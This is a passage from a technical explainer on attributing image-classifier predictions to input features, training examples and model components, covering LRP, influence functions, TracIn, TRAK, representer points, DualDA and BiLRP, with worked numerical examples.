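# Explaining model decisions through interactions between test and training inputs

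## The three things a prediction can be traced to

Attribution methods score how much different factors contributed to a trained model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of factor: the features of the input, the examples in the training data, and the components inside the model. Separate research communities studied each kind, mostly in isolation, and ended up with different words for similar ideas. Some newer methods score two kinds together, and can show, for example, which part of a training photograph mattered for which part of a new one.

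In *DualView* and its later, extended version, DualXDA, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) trained the image classifier VGG-16 on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of animal photographs. They then gave the network a new picture of a wolf as the test input, the input whose prediction they wanted to explain, and the network classified it as a wolf. One can ask which pixels, training images and internal concepts mattered for that result.

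A heat map of the pixels marked the ears, the fur and parts of the background in red, as evidence for "wolf", and the eyes and snout in blue, as evidence against it. This is odd, since most people would consider the face the most wolf-like part of the picture. The heat map doesn't show where the network learned to treat a snout as evidence against "wolf".

The training images were ranked by score. Images with positive scores are proponents of the prediction, and those with negative scores are opponents. The strongest proponents were photographs of wolves in grass or among leaves, and the strongest opponents were photographs of foxes. The foxes may help explain the blue snout, but the list alone cannot confirm this, because a fox photograph could count against "wolf" because of the fox's muzzle, its colour or the field behind it. Similarly, the wolf photographs could count in favour because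 of the wolves' fur or the leaves.

A concept is a pattern that the model represents internally, and researchers identify it with a neuron, a channel (the neurons of one layer that apply the same filter at every position of the image) or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of neurons). Suppose that one channel in the wolf network responds to pointed ears and another to narrow muzzles. An explanation in terms of concepts would give the ear channel a positive score and the muzzle channel a negative one. It would not show where in the picture the muzzle is or which training images led the network to use it. Zhang and colleagues count neurons, attention heads, whole layers and circuits as components that can receive scores, and researchers can score a component without knowing what it represents. To call it a concept, they also need evidence that it responds to one recognisable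 pattern.

### Embeddings, logits and similarity scores

Much of what follows depends on cutting a classifier in two just before its last layer. Everything below the cut is the feature extractor $f$, a nonlinear function that turns an input $x$ into a vector of activations $f(x)$, the embedding of $x$. Above the cut sits a single linear layer with one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$:

$$\text{logit}_c(x) = w_c \cdot f(x)$$

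The logit is the raw score for class $c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, because the probability of "wolf" also changes when the logit for "fox" changes, even if the evidence for "wolf" stays the same. Many networks add a constant, the bias, to each logit. Appending a 1 to every embedding lets $w_c$ include the bias.

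The embedding is small compared with the network that produces it. In ResNet-50, another image classifier that Yolcu and colleagues tested, the embedding has 2,048 entries, while the network has about 25.6 million parameters. The similarity score of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $f(x) \cdot f(x')$. It is large when the same entries are strongly active in both. The score can be much lower or higher than a person would expect from how alike two pictures look, because the extractor keeps whatever information helped with its training task.

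The logit is a sum with one term $w_{cm} f_m(x)$ for each entry $m$ of the embedding, so the last layer needs no special explanation method. The extractor is hard to explain because it computes the embedding from the pixels through millions of nonlinear steps.

### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, by their contribution to an output. For a linear model $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the natural score of feature $i$ is its term $w_i x_i$. Samek, Arras and colleagues give three advantages of this score in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The scores add up to the output apart from the bias, their signs separate support from contradiction, and they depend both on the feature's presence in the input and on the model's use of it. The gradient, a popular alternative, has none of these properties.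 For a linear model it equals $w_i$ whatever the input, so a feature gets the same score whether it is present or absent.

Deep networks don't provide such a sum directly, and for some functions no sum over single features is natural. Samek and colleagues give the example $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, in which the two inputs matter only jointly. Researchers have tried several workarounds. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input and takes the scores from that model. Occlusion covers patches of an image with grey squares and records how the output changes. Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

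Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) takes the network's own layers as its guide, and several of the joint methods build on it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward on the test input and store every activation.
2. Choose a class and set the relevance of its output neuron to the logit. For the wolf picture one would normally choose "wolf", but starting from "fox" is equally possible and yields the evidence for a fox.
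3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed in the forward run.
4. Add up the shares that arrive at each lower neuron and repeat, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ the relevance that $k$ already has. Neuron $j$ contributed $a_j w_{jk}$ to the input of $k$. The basic rule is then

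$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

The fractions for each $k$ add up to one, so $k$ passes on all of its relevance. Summing over all $k$ gives $\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$, a property called conservation. When it holds at every layer, the pixel scores add up to the logit. Real networks satisfy it only approximately, because biases also contribute to a neuron's input and take a share of the relevance. Activation functions need no rule of their own. The common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, passes relevance through unchanged, as *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) notes.

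In a small example, a layer has two neurons, A and B, with activations 1 and 2. They feed two neurons, P and Q, in the layer above. A has weight 3 to P and 2 to Q, and B has weight 0.5 to P and −0.5 to Q. P therefore receives 3 + 1 = 4, and Q receives 2 − 1 = 1. The logit is 2 times P minus 2 times Q, or 8 − 2 = 6, so P has relevance 8 and Q has relevance −2.

P passes three quarters of its 8 to A and one quarter to B, so A gets 6 and B gets 2. A contributed 2 to Q's total of 1 and B contributed −1, so their fractions are 2 and −1. Multiplying these by Q's −2 gives −4 to A and +2 to B. A therefore has 6 − 4 = 2 and B has 2 + 2 = 4, and the sum is 6, as conservation requires. B gains credit from Q because it lowered the activation of a neuron that counts against the class.

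Multiplying each activation by the logit's gradient gives the same numbers. Near these activations, the logit rises by 2 for each unit of A or B, and multiplying by the activations 1 and 2 gives 2 and 4 again. The results match because in ReLU networks the basic rule reduces to something close to input times gradient, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains. The basic rule's results are therefore noisy in deep networks, as gradients are. The rule is also numerically unstable when contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, as they do at Q. If Q's total had been 0.01 instead of 1, the fractions would have been in the hundreds.

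The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator, which tames such fractions at the price of absorbing some relevance. The z-plus rule, which *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares with other variants, ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones only. Here are the results for the same two neurons, with an exaggerated constant of 1 in the epsilon rule:

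| Rule | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Epsilon (constant = 1) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Z-plus | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The basic and z-plus rules both conserve the logit exactly, but they give different results for which neuron mattered more. When Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, they warned that a decomposition that satisfies conservation might not be unique or meaningful. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If contributions of 3 and −1 produce an output of 2, this scheme assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. The total is still correct, but the feature with the negative contribution now appears to support the class.

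The choice of rule is therefore part of the explanation. For the wolf heat map, Yolcu and colleagues used a common combination: the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, and, in the lowest ten layers, a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs to make the map easier to read. Neither the z-plus nor the flat rule can turn positive relevance negative, so the negative relevance shown in blue on the wolf's snout must have arisen in the fully connected layers. The layers below only passed it down to the pixels. The flat rule also makes the map coarse, so the map is more reliable about the snout region than about the exact outline. Researchers disagree about whether LRP maps are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computes.

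### Two readings of "contributed"

Occlusion measures how much the logit would change without a neuron, while LRP divides the existing logit among the neurons, so the two methods can give different results without either being wrong. The two-neuron layer shows this. Setting A to zero lowers P to 1 and would lower Q to −1, but the ReLU holds Q at 0, so the logit drops from 6 to 2. Setting B to zero instead makes P 3 and Q 2, and the logit is again 2. By occlusion, A and B each have an effect of 4, and these effects add up to 8 although the logit was only 6. The basic LRP rule gave A 2 and B 4.

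Claims about training data have the same ambiguity. Training data attribution scores training examples by their contribution to, or influence on, an output. The sentence "this fox photograph contributed to the prediction" can mean that removing the photograph and retraining the model would change the prediction (the counterfactual reading), or that the photograph supplies one term in a sum that equals the prediction (the decomposition reading).

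The standard counterfactual test, leave-one-out, deletes one training example, retrains the model under the same procedure, and compares the outputs. Doing this exactly requires one training run per example, and it can miss effects that examples have jointly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats removing a whole subset as the ideal, and observes that many practical methods score a subset by adding its members' scores, which ignores any interaction between them.

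A counterfactual definition of influence still leaves several choices open. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of a training example as the expected difference between a measured behaviour after an intervention and the same behaviour before it. One has to specify the behaviour (the logit, say, or the loss), the intervention (removing the example, or giving it more weight) and the training process that follows (full retraining, or a single update step). The paper tests how much these choices matter using a simple classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The classifier's training objective has a single optimum, so accurate counterfactual models take little compute to produce. Removing an example and increasing its weight generally gave different rankings of the training data, as did measuring the logit instead of the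 loss. Rankings from a single update step were nearly uncorrelated with rankings from a small reweighting followed by re-optimisation. Two methods can therefore disagree about the wolf's most influential training images without either being wrong.

The decomposition reading starts from the last layer. Suppose that the weight vector for "wolf" is itself a weighted sum of training embeddings, $w_c = \sum_i \lambda_i f(x_i)$. Substituting this into the formula for the logit gives

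$$\text{logit}_c(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, f(x_i) \cdot f(x)$$

Each training example $x_i$ contributes its coefficient times its similarity score with the test input. These contributions add up to the logit, as LRP's relevances do, and computing them requires no retraining once the coefficients are known.

Removing a training image with a large term does not necessarily have a large effect. If the training set contains two copies of the same wolf photograph, both can have positive terms, but if one copy is deleted, retraining can increase the coefficient of the other and leave the logit unchanged. Removing an image with a small term can also have a large effect, because the sum treats the extractor as fixed even though every training image helped to shape it. A photograph with a coefficient of zero may still have contributed to the network's ability to detect muzzles, and full retraining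 without it could change the embedding of every other picture.

Similarity scores decompose a prediction, and Li and colleagues show that they also have an exact counterfactual meaning. If the extractor is held fixed, one step that raises the output for training example $x_i$ adds $\eta f(x_i)$ to the weight vector, where $\eta$ is the step size. The output for the test input $x$ then changes by $\eta \, f(x_i) \cdot f(x)$, the similarity score times a constant. Unlike ordinary training, this step ignores the label of $x_i$, so a fox and a wolf with the same embedding would receive the same score.

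Influence functions score a training image by estimating how removing it would change the prediction, without retraining the model. DualDA, which produced the list of wolves and foxes, instead splits the logit of a substitute last layer into one term per training image.

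## Scoring training examples for a single prediction

Influence functions, gradient similarity, representer points and DualDA all score a training example by multiplying a vector that depends on the test input by a vector that depends on the training example. The vectors differ between methods, which affects what a score means and how long it takes to compute. On one set of animal photographs, the time per test input ranged from a few milliseconds to 35 minutes, depending on the method.

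### Influence functions

Statisticians first used influence functions to study how outliers affect linear models. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method changes a training example's weight by a tiny amount instead of deleting the example, because calculus gives the effect of a tiny change without retraining.

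Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. If one adds $\varepsilon$ times the loss of example $x_i$ to this average, the minimum moves. For small $\varepsilon$, it moves at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(x_i)$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in their values. If the loss curves steeply along one parameter (a second derivative of 4) and gently along another (0.25), a push of 1 on each moves the first by 0.25 and the second by 4.

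Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the test loss gives the change in the test loss. With the sign flipped, so that proponents get positive scores, the result is

$$\text{score}_{\text{IF}}(x, x_i) = \nabla \ell(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x_i)$$

The method computes the test loss for the class being explained, such as "wolf", so it doesn't need the test input's true label. A positive score means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in the prediction, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains. Dividing the score by $n$ estimates how much the test loss would rise. Some published versions of the formula begin with a minus sign and others don't, so comparing two implementations requires checking what "positive" means in each.

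The Hessian is the hardest part to compute because it has a row and a column for every parameter, or about 650 trillion entries for ResNet-50. Koh and Liang therefore used LiSSA, an algorithm that approximates the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient without writing out the matrix. LiSSA uses the series $H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$, which holds if $H$ is suitably scaled. For a single parameter with $H = 0.5$, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. Each further term requires one more product of the Hessian with a vector, and LiSSA estimates these products from samples of the training data. The whole calculation must be repeated for every new test input.

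Two later variants do most of the computation in advance. The Arnoldi method finds the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors and inverts only that part of the matrix. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easier to invert.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of deep networks. Their Hessians can also have negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downward in some directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal. This stabilizes the calculation but changes what it estimates. If the constant is very large, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the score ranks training examples by the dot product of the two gradients.

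### Gradient similarity

That dot product also has a meaning of its own. One step of gradient descent on $x_i$ with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(x_i)$. To a first approximation, it changes the test loss by $-\eta\, \nabla \ell(x) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_i)$. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up this effect over the course of training:

$$\text{score}_{\text{TracIn}}(x, x_i) = \sum_e \eta_e \, \nabla \ell_e(x) \cdot \nabla \ell_e(x_i)$$

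The index $e$ runs over saved copies of the model from different epochs, and each copy has its own gradients and step size. A positive score means that training on $x_i$ tended to lower the loss on the test input. TracIn doesn't require a Hessian or assume that training converged, but it requires the gradient of every training example at every saved epoch. A ResNet-50 gradient is about 100 megabytes at ordinary precision. When Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) ran TracIn in *DualXDA*, they therefore compressed each gradient to 128 numbers with a random projection that approximately preserves dot products.

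GradCos, which Charpiat and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses only the final model and divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\text{score}_{\text{GradCos}}(x, x_i) = \frac{\nabla \ell(x) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(x_i) \rVert}$$

The last layer shows why the lengths matter. For the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the weight vector $w_c$ is $e_c(x) f(x)$, where $e_c(x)$ is the model's error on class $c$: its predicted probability, minus 1 if $c$ is the label. The dot product of two last-layer gradients is therefore

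$$\Big(\sum_c e_c(x)\, e_c(x_i)\Big) \; f(x) \cdot f(x_i)$$

The first factor, the error factor, depends on how wrong the model still is about each of the two inputs. The second is their similarity score. Suppose a network with two classes classifies a test picture as a wolf with probability 0.9. A training wolf that it classifies correctly with probability 0.99 has an error factor of 0.002, while a training fox that it classifies correctly with probability 0.6 has an error factor of −0.08. If both are equally similar to the test picture, the fox's score is 40 times as large in magnitude as the wolf's.

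Hard, unusual or mislabelled training examples have large errors, so they can appear near the top of the list for many different predictions. GradCos removes this effect. In the two-class case, the error factor becomes +1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't, and the other factor is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. However, a common way to find mislabelled examples is to look for those with an unusually large influence on their own prediction, and GradCos can't be used for this because every example scores exactly 1 with itself.

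### TRAK and newer counterfactual estimators

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the network into a model for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the network's output with a linear approximation around the trained parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Shorten every gradient with a random projection. Call the result $\phi(x)$.
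3. Apply a simplified version of the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Move all scores toward zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to zero.

For a single model, the third step gives

$$\text{score}_{\text{TRAK}}(x, x_i) = \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(x_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of $x_i$. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian but has only one row for each entry of a shortened gradient (2,048 in Yolcu and colleagues' experiments). The factor $1 - p_i$ makes the score nearly zero for examples that the model classifies correctly with near certainty.

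Any counterfactual score from a single model can be affected by the random seed used in training. Two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models if their seeds differ, and no training example can account for that difference. Averaging over several models in step 4 reduces the seed's effect but requires training more models. Park and colleagues still needed far fewer models than the earlier datamodels approach, which fits scores to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. TRAK predicted the effects of changing the training set about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

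By 2026, researchers could compute influence almost exactly for small models, but only for one prediction at a time. MAGIC, a method Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates a test prediction backward through the entire training run. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each training example's weight, and the run doesn't need to have converged. Each prediction takes about as much computation as another training run.

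Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to spread that computation across many predictions. An exact influence is the product of the test input's gradient and a matrix describing how the final parameters respond to each training weight, so one backward run can process a weighted mixture of many test gradients. The paper proposes two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is meant to recover the influence values, and SPELL is meant to predict what happens after retraining.

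To test the predictions, Chen and colleagues removed a random 1% of a small classifier's training images, retrained it, and compared the actual changes on 500 test images with the predicted ones. They did this for 300 random removals. MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual changes, but required 500 backward runs. SPELL reached 0.34 with 50 runs and 0.45 with 100, which was better than the other methods with the same number of runs but much less accurate than MAGIC.

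Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, compute gradients for the training examples in advance. Starting from the trained model, they run several steps of gradient descent with one example's weight slightly raised, then again with it slightly lowered, and store the resulting parameter changes. For a new test input, they run both altered models and score the example by the difference in their outputs. This requires no gradients at test time, but it takes two forward passes for every pair of test input and training example. They tested the method on a network with only 110,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.49 for random subsets of the training data. It was only 0.022 for the removal of single examples, although this matched or exceeded the strongest methods they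 compared it with.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores training examples by how much more uncertain a probabilistic stand-in for the network would be about the test input without them. When selecting a group, the method can avoid near-duplicates, since a second copy of an image removes little further uncertainty. Scores for single examples have no sign, so they cannot separate proponents from opponents. The stand-in's uncertainty also doesn't depend on the labels, so relabelling a fox as a wolf would leave that image's score unchanged as long as the network stayed the same.

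### Representer points

Representer points, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018, divide up the logit instead of estimating the effect of a change. This requires each weight vector $w_c$ to be a weighted sum of training embeddings. An ordinary last layer need not have this form, so Yeh and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on large weights and left the feature extractor fixed. The retrained layer minimises

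$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ell(x_i)$$

where $W$ contains all the weight vectors and $C$ sets the importance of the training loss relative to the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w_c$ is zero. The penalty contributes $w_c$ to this derivative, and each training example contributes its embedding $f(x_i)$ times $C$ times the slope of its loss. Solving for $w_c$ gives

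$$w_c = \sum_i \lambda_{ic}\, f(x_i), \qquad \lambda_{ic} = -C\, \frac{\partial \ell(x_i)}{\partial\, \text{logit}_c(x_i)}$$

Without the penalty, $w_c$ would drop out of the equation and the decomposition would be lost. The score is one term of the resulting sum:

$$\text{score}_{\text{RP}}(x, x_i) = \lambda_{ic}\, f(x_i) \cdot f(x)$$

The score combines the test input's embedding with the training example's embedding, which is multiplied by a coefficient. For a new test input, computing the scores takes one forward pass through the network and no gradients.

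For the standard loss, the coefficient of a wolf photograph for the class "wolf" is $C$ times one minus its predicted probability of being a wolf. That probability never reaches exactly 1, so the coefficient is never exactly zero. Every wolf in the training set supports the prediction a little, while every other animal counts against it a little. The list of contributing images is therefore very long, and the top few may account for only a small part of the logit.

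### Deriving the DualDA score

Yolcu and colleagues kept the penalty and replaced the loss. DualDA removes the network's last layer and fits a support vector machine (SVM) to the training embeddings in its place. The SVM is a surrogate: DualDA explains its output instead of the network's. The particular kind, a multiclass SVM that Crammer and Singer described in 2001, solves this problem:

$$\min_{W,\,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_i}\!\cdot f_i - w_c\cdot f_i \ge 1 - \xi_i \;\text{ for all } c \neq y_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

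Here $f_i$ is short for $f(x_i)$, and $y_i$ is the label of $x_i$. Under the constraint, the logit of the correct class should exceed every other logit by at least 1. If it doesn't, $\xi_i$ is the shortfall, and the objective adds a penalty of $C\xi_i$. An example lies on the margin when the logit of its correct class exceeds the largest other logit by exactly 1.

Standard optimisation theory assigns each constraint a multiplier $\alpha_{ic} \ge 0$, which is zero if the example satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The multipliers of one example add up to at most $C$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_c$ to zero, as with representer points, gives

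$$w_c = \sum_i \lambda_{ic} f_i, \qquad \lambda_{ic} = \begin{cases} \sum_{k \neq y_i} \alpha_{ik} & \text{if } c = y_i \\ -\alpha_{ic} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As with representer points, the scores are the terms of the resulting sum for the logit:

$$\text{score}_{\text{DualDA}}(x, x_i) = \lambda_{ic}\, f_i \cdot f(x)$$

The terms add up exactly to the SVM's logit, so they match the network's own logit only as closely as the SVM approximates the network's last layer. Since each score is a multiple of a dot product of embeddings, an extension called XDA can trace it back to the pixels of both images.

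The signs in DualDA's formula limit which training examples can be proponents or opponents. A training example's coefficient is never negative for its own class and never positive for any other. If the entries of the embedding also cannot be negative, as they are after a ReLU, then similarity scores cannot be negative. Every proponent of "wolf" must then have the label "wolf", and every opponent must have some other label. The formula therefore explains why the strongest proponents of the wolf prediction were all wolves. The network does affect which wolves they were, and why the strongest opponents were foxes rather than, say, horses.

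### Why few examples count, and what C does

A small example shows where the zeros come from. Suppose that the embedding has two entries, there are two classes, and the training set consists of two wolves and a fox. The test input has the embedding (2, 1), and we want to explain its logit for "wolf". Solving the SVM problem by hand for two values of $C$ gives these results:

| Training example | Embedding | Similarity to test input | Coefficient, C = 1 | Score, C = 1 | Coefficient, C = 0.02 | Score, C = 0.02 |
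|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Wolf 2 | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Fox | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Sum (logit for "wolf") | | | | 0.5 | | 0.14 |

With $C = 1$, wolf 1 and the fox lie on the margin, with leads of exactly 1. Wolf 2 has a lead of 3, which is more than its constraint requires, so its multiplier and score are both zero, even though it is by far the most similar to the test input. Deleting it and refitting the SVM would leave the weights unchanged. The examples with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors, which are the hardest for the SVM to separate from another class. An image can therefore score zero because it is such a typical wolf that the boundary between the classes doesn't depend on it, and not because it is irrelevant in the everyday sense.

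With $C = 0.02$, the penalty on large weights keeps them so small that no example reaches a lead of 1. All three examples become support vectors, and each coefficient has the maximum size, $C$. The scores now depend only on similarity, and wolf 2 moves from last to first among the proponents. Lowering $C$ thus spreads the logit over many examples instead of a few borderline cases. On AwA2 with $C = 0.1$, Yolcu and colleagues found that the top 0.1% of the training images accounted for essentially all of the attribution. LiSSA, TracIn and GradCos spread theirs much more widely.

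Users of DualDA have to choose $C$, and the table shows that this choice can change which image appears to matter most. In Yolcu and colleagues' tests, the best value also depended on the purpose. For example, finding all the images that contained an artificial shortcut required a low $C$.

### Agreement with influence functions

DualDA's scores divide up a logit, and Yolcu and colleagues also give them a counterfactual meaning. According to their Theorem 3.1, when one training example's loss is given slightly less weight in an SVM, the test logit falls at a rate equal to that example's DualDA score, unless the example lies exactly on the margin.

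The exception comes from the shape of the SVM's loss, the hinge loss, which is zero when an example's lead is above 1 and rises in a straight line as the lead drops below 1. When the lead is above 1, the slope is zero, so changing the example's weight has no effect, and its DualDA score is also zero. When the lead is below 1, the slope is constant and the example's coefficient has size $C$. At exactly 1, the loss has a kink and no single slope.

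In the table, wolf 1 is such an exception when $C = 1$. Its DualDA score is 1, but slightly reducing its weight doesn't change the logit, because its coefficient of 0.5 is still below the maximum. Deleting it lowers the logit by 0.67, from 0.5 to about −0.17. This drop is smaller than the DualDA score because wolf 2 becomes a support vector and takes over part of wolf 1's role.

Few examples lie exactly on the margin, so Yolcu and colleagues describe the agreement as holding for almost all data points, but the exceptions can include every example with a non-zero score. If the SVM can separate the classes and $C$ is high, every support vector lies on the margin, and the theorem covers only examples that both methods score as zero.

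The proof also treats the Hessian of the SVM's objective as the identity matrix, which is valid only if no other training example lies on the margin. The theorem doesn't state this condition. With $C = 0.1$ in the small example, wolf 1 is below the margin and has a score of 0.2, so the theorem should apply to it. But wolf 2 lies on the margin, so if wolf 1's weight is reduced slightly, wolf 2's coefficient rises to compensate and the logit doesn't change. Wolf 1's true influence is therefore 0. With $C = 0.02$, no example lies on the margin, and the theorem holds for all three.

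It therefore seems safer to read a DualDA score as a training example's share of the SVM's logit than as a prediction of what would happen without that example. Even where the theorem holds, it applies only to the SVM, with the feature extractor held fixed.

### What the scores cost

Yolcu and colleagues timed the methods on 2,000 test images from each of three datasets, using one A100 graphics processor. DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image. LiSSA took about 35 minutes for a single AwA2 image, or almost seven weeks for all 2,000, even with the large simplification of computing the gradients and the Hessian for only the last layer of the network.

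These times leave out preparation. DualDA first has to compute the training embeddings and fit the SVM, and the faster versions of influence functions have to prepare their approximate Hessians. DualDA was 4,000 to 11,000 times as fast as the most efficient version of influence functions without preparation, and 175 to 520 times as fast with it. The abstract of the published paper, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025), gives the same maximum speedup of 11,000 times, and a maximum of 4.1 million times over the original influence functions, which was measured on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On AwA2, DualDA was about 540,000 times as fast as LiSSA.

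| Method | From the test input | From the training example | Main work for a new test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | Loss gradient | Loss gradient, multiplied by the inverse Hessian | Approximating the inverse Hessian product; about 35 minutes on AwA2 |
| TracIn | Loss gradients at several epochs | Loss gradients at the same epochs, times the step sizes | One backward pass per saved epoch; more than 1 second on AwA2 |
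| GradCos | Loss gradient, scaled to length 1 | Loss gradient, scaled to length 1 | One backward pass; more than 1 second on AwA2 |
| TRAK | Shortened output gradient | Shortened output gradient, corrected for curvature and error | One backward pass per model |
| Representer points | Embedding | Embedding times a coefficient that is almost never zero | One forward pass and a dot product with every training embedding |
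| DualDA | Embedding | Embedding times a coefficient that is often zero | One forward pass and a dot product with every support vector; 0.2 to 4 milliseconds across three datasets |

The difference in speed comes mostly from the size of the vectors. A ResNet-50 embedding takes up about 8 kilobytes, roughly 12,000 times less than a full gradient. DualDA also needs to store only the support vectors' embeddings. On AwA2, it needed 370 times less storage than TracIn, even though TracIn's gradients had been compressed.

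Fitting the SVM could become the bottleneck on larger datasets. In the worst case, fitting time grows with the square of the number of training examples, and the standard algorithm is sequential, so it gains little from a graphics processor. Yolcu and colleagues report that stopping the fitting early worked well for them. They present the method as a way to analyse large language models, but they timed it only on image classifiers, the largest being ResNet-50.

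## Explaining why a model finds two inputs similar

DualDA's score for a training example depends on the similarity score between that example and the test input. The similarity score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether two wolf pictures match because of the animals' fur or the leaves behind them. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians divide the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each input. Researchers have used BiLRP to show that some widely used image models rate photographs as similar because of logos, printed labels or people in the background.

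### Why features have to be scored in pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from a linear feature extractor, $f(x) = Wx$. Its similarity score expands into

$$f(x) \cdot f(x') = \sum_{i,i'} (W_{:i} \cdot W_{:i'})\; x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

The column $W_{:i}$ holds the weights of feature $i$ in every entry of the embedding. Each term contains one feature of $x$ and one feature of $x'$, and is zero if either feature is zero.

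Suppose that a picture has only two features, ears and grass. The first entry of its embedding equals the value for ears, and the second equals ears plus grass. The test picture has ears 2 and grass 1, so its embedding is (2, 3). The training picture has ears 1 and grass 3, so its embedding is (1, 4). The similarity score is 2 + 12 = 14, and the formula divides it as follows:

| | Training ears | Training grass |
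|---|---|---|
| Test ears | 4 | 6 |
| Test grass | 1 | 3 |

The largest term joins the test picture's ears to the training picture's grass, because the second entry of the embedding adds ears and grass into a single number. An ordinary heat map of the test picture would show only the row totals, 10 for ears and 4 for grass, and would not show this mismatch. The row totals also depend on the training picture. If it had no grass, the score for the test picture's ears would drop from 10 to 4, although the test picture hadn't changed.

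A deep extractor doesn't provide such a sum directly. Eberle and colleagues get one from a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function near a reference point as a constant, plus terms for single features, plus terms for pairs of features, and so on. An explanation that uses the pair terms is a second-order explanation, while an ordinary heat map is a first-order one. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the embedding. For such networks, if the reference point is close to zero, the constant and the single-feature terms vanish and the pair terms add up to the similarity score $y$:

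$$R_{ii'} = x_i\, x'_{i'} \,[\nabla^2 y]_{ii'}$$

This method is called Hessian × Product. Its Hessian contains second derivatives with respect to the features of the two inputs, whereas the Hessian in influence functions contains second derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Hessian × Product gives the same result as combining many input-times-gradient heat maps, so it is just as noisy in deep networks.

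### Deriving BiLRP

BiLRP reduces this noise by passing relevance down layer by layer, as LRP does, but from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons:

1. Run both inputs through the extractor and store every activation.
2. Give each pair consisting of the same embedding entry in both inputs the relevance $f_k(x)\, f_k(x')$, and give all other pairs zero. These values add up to the similarity score.
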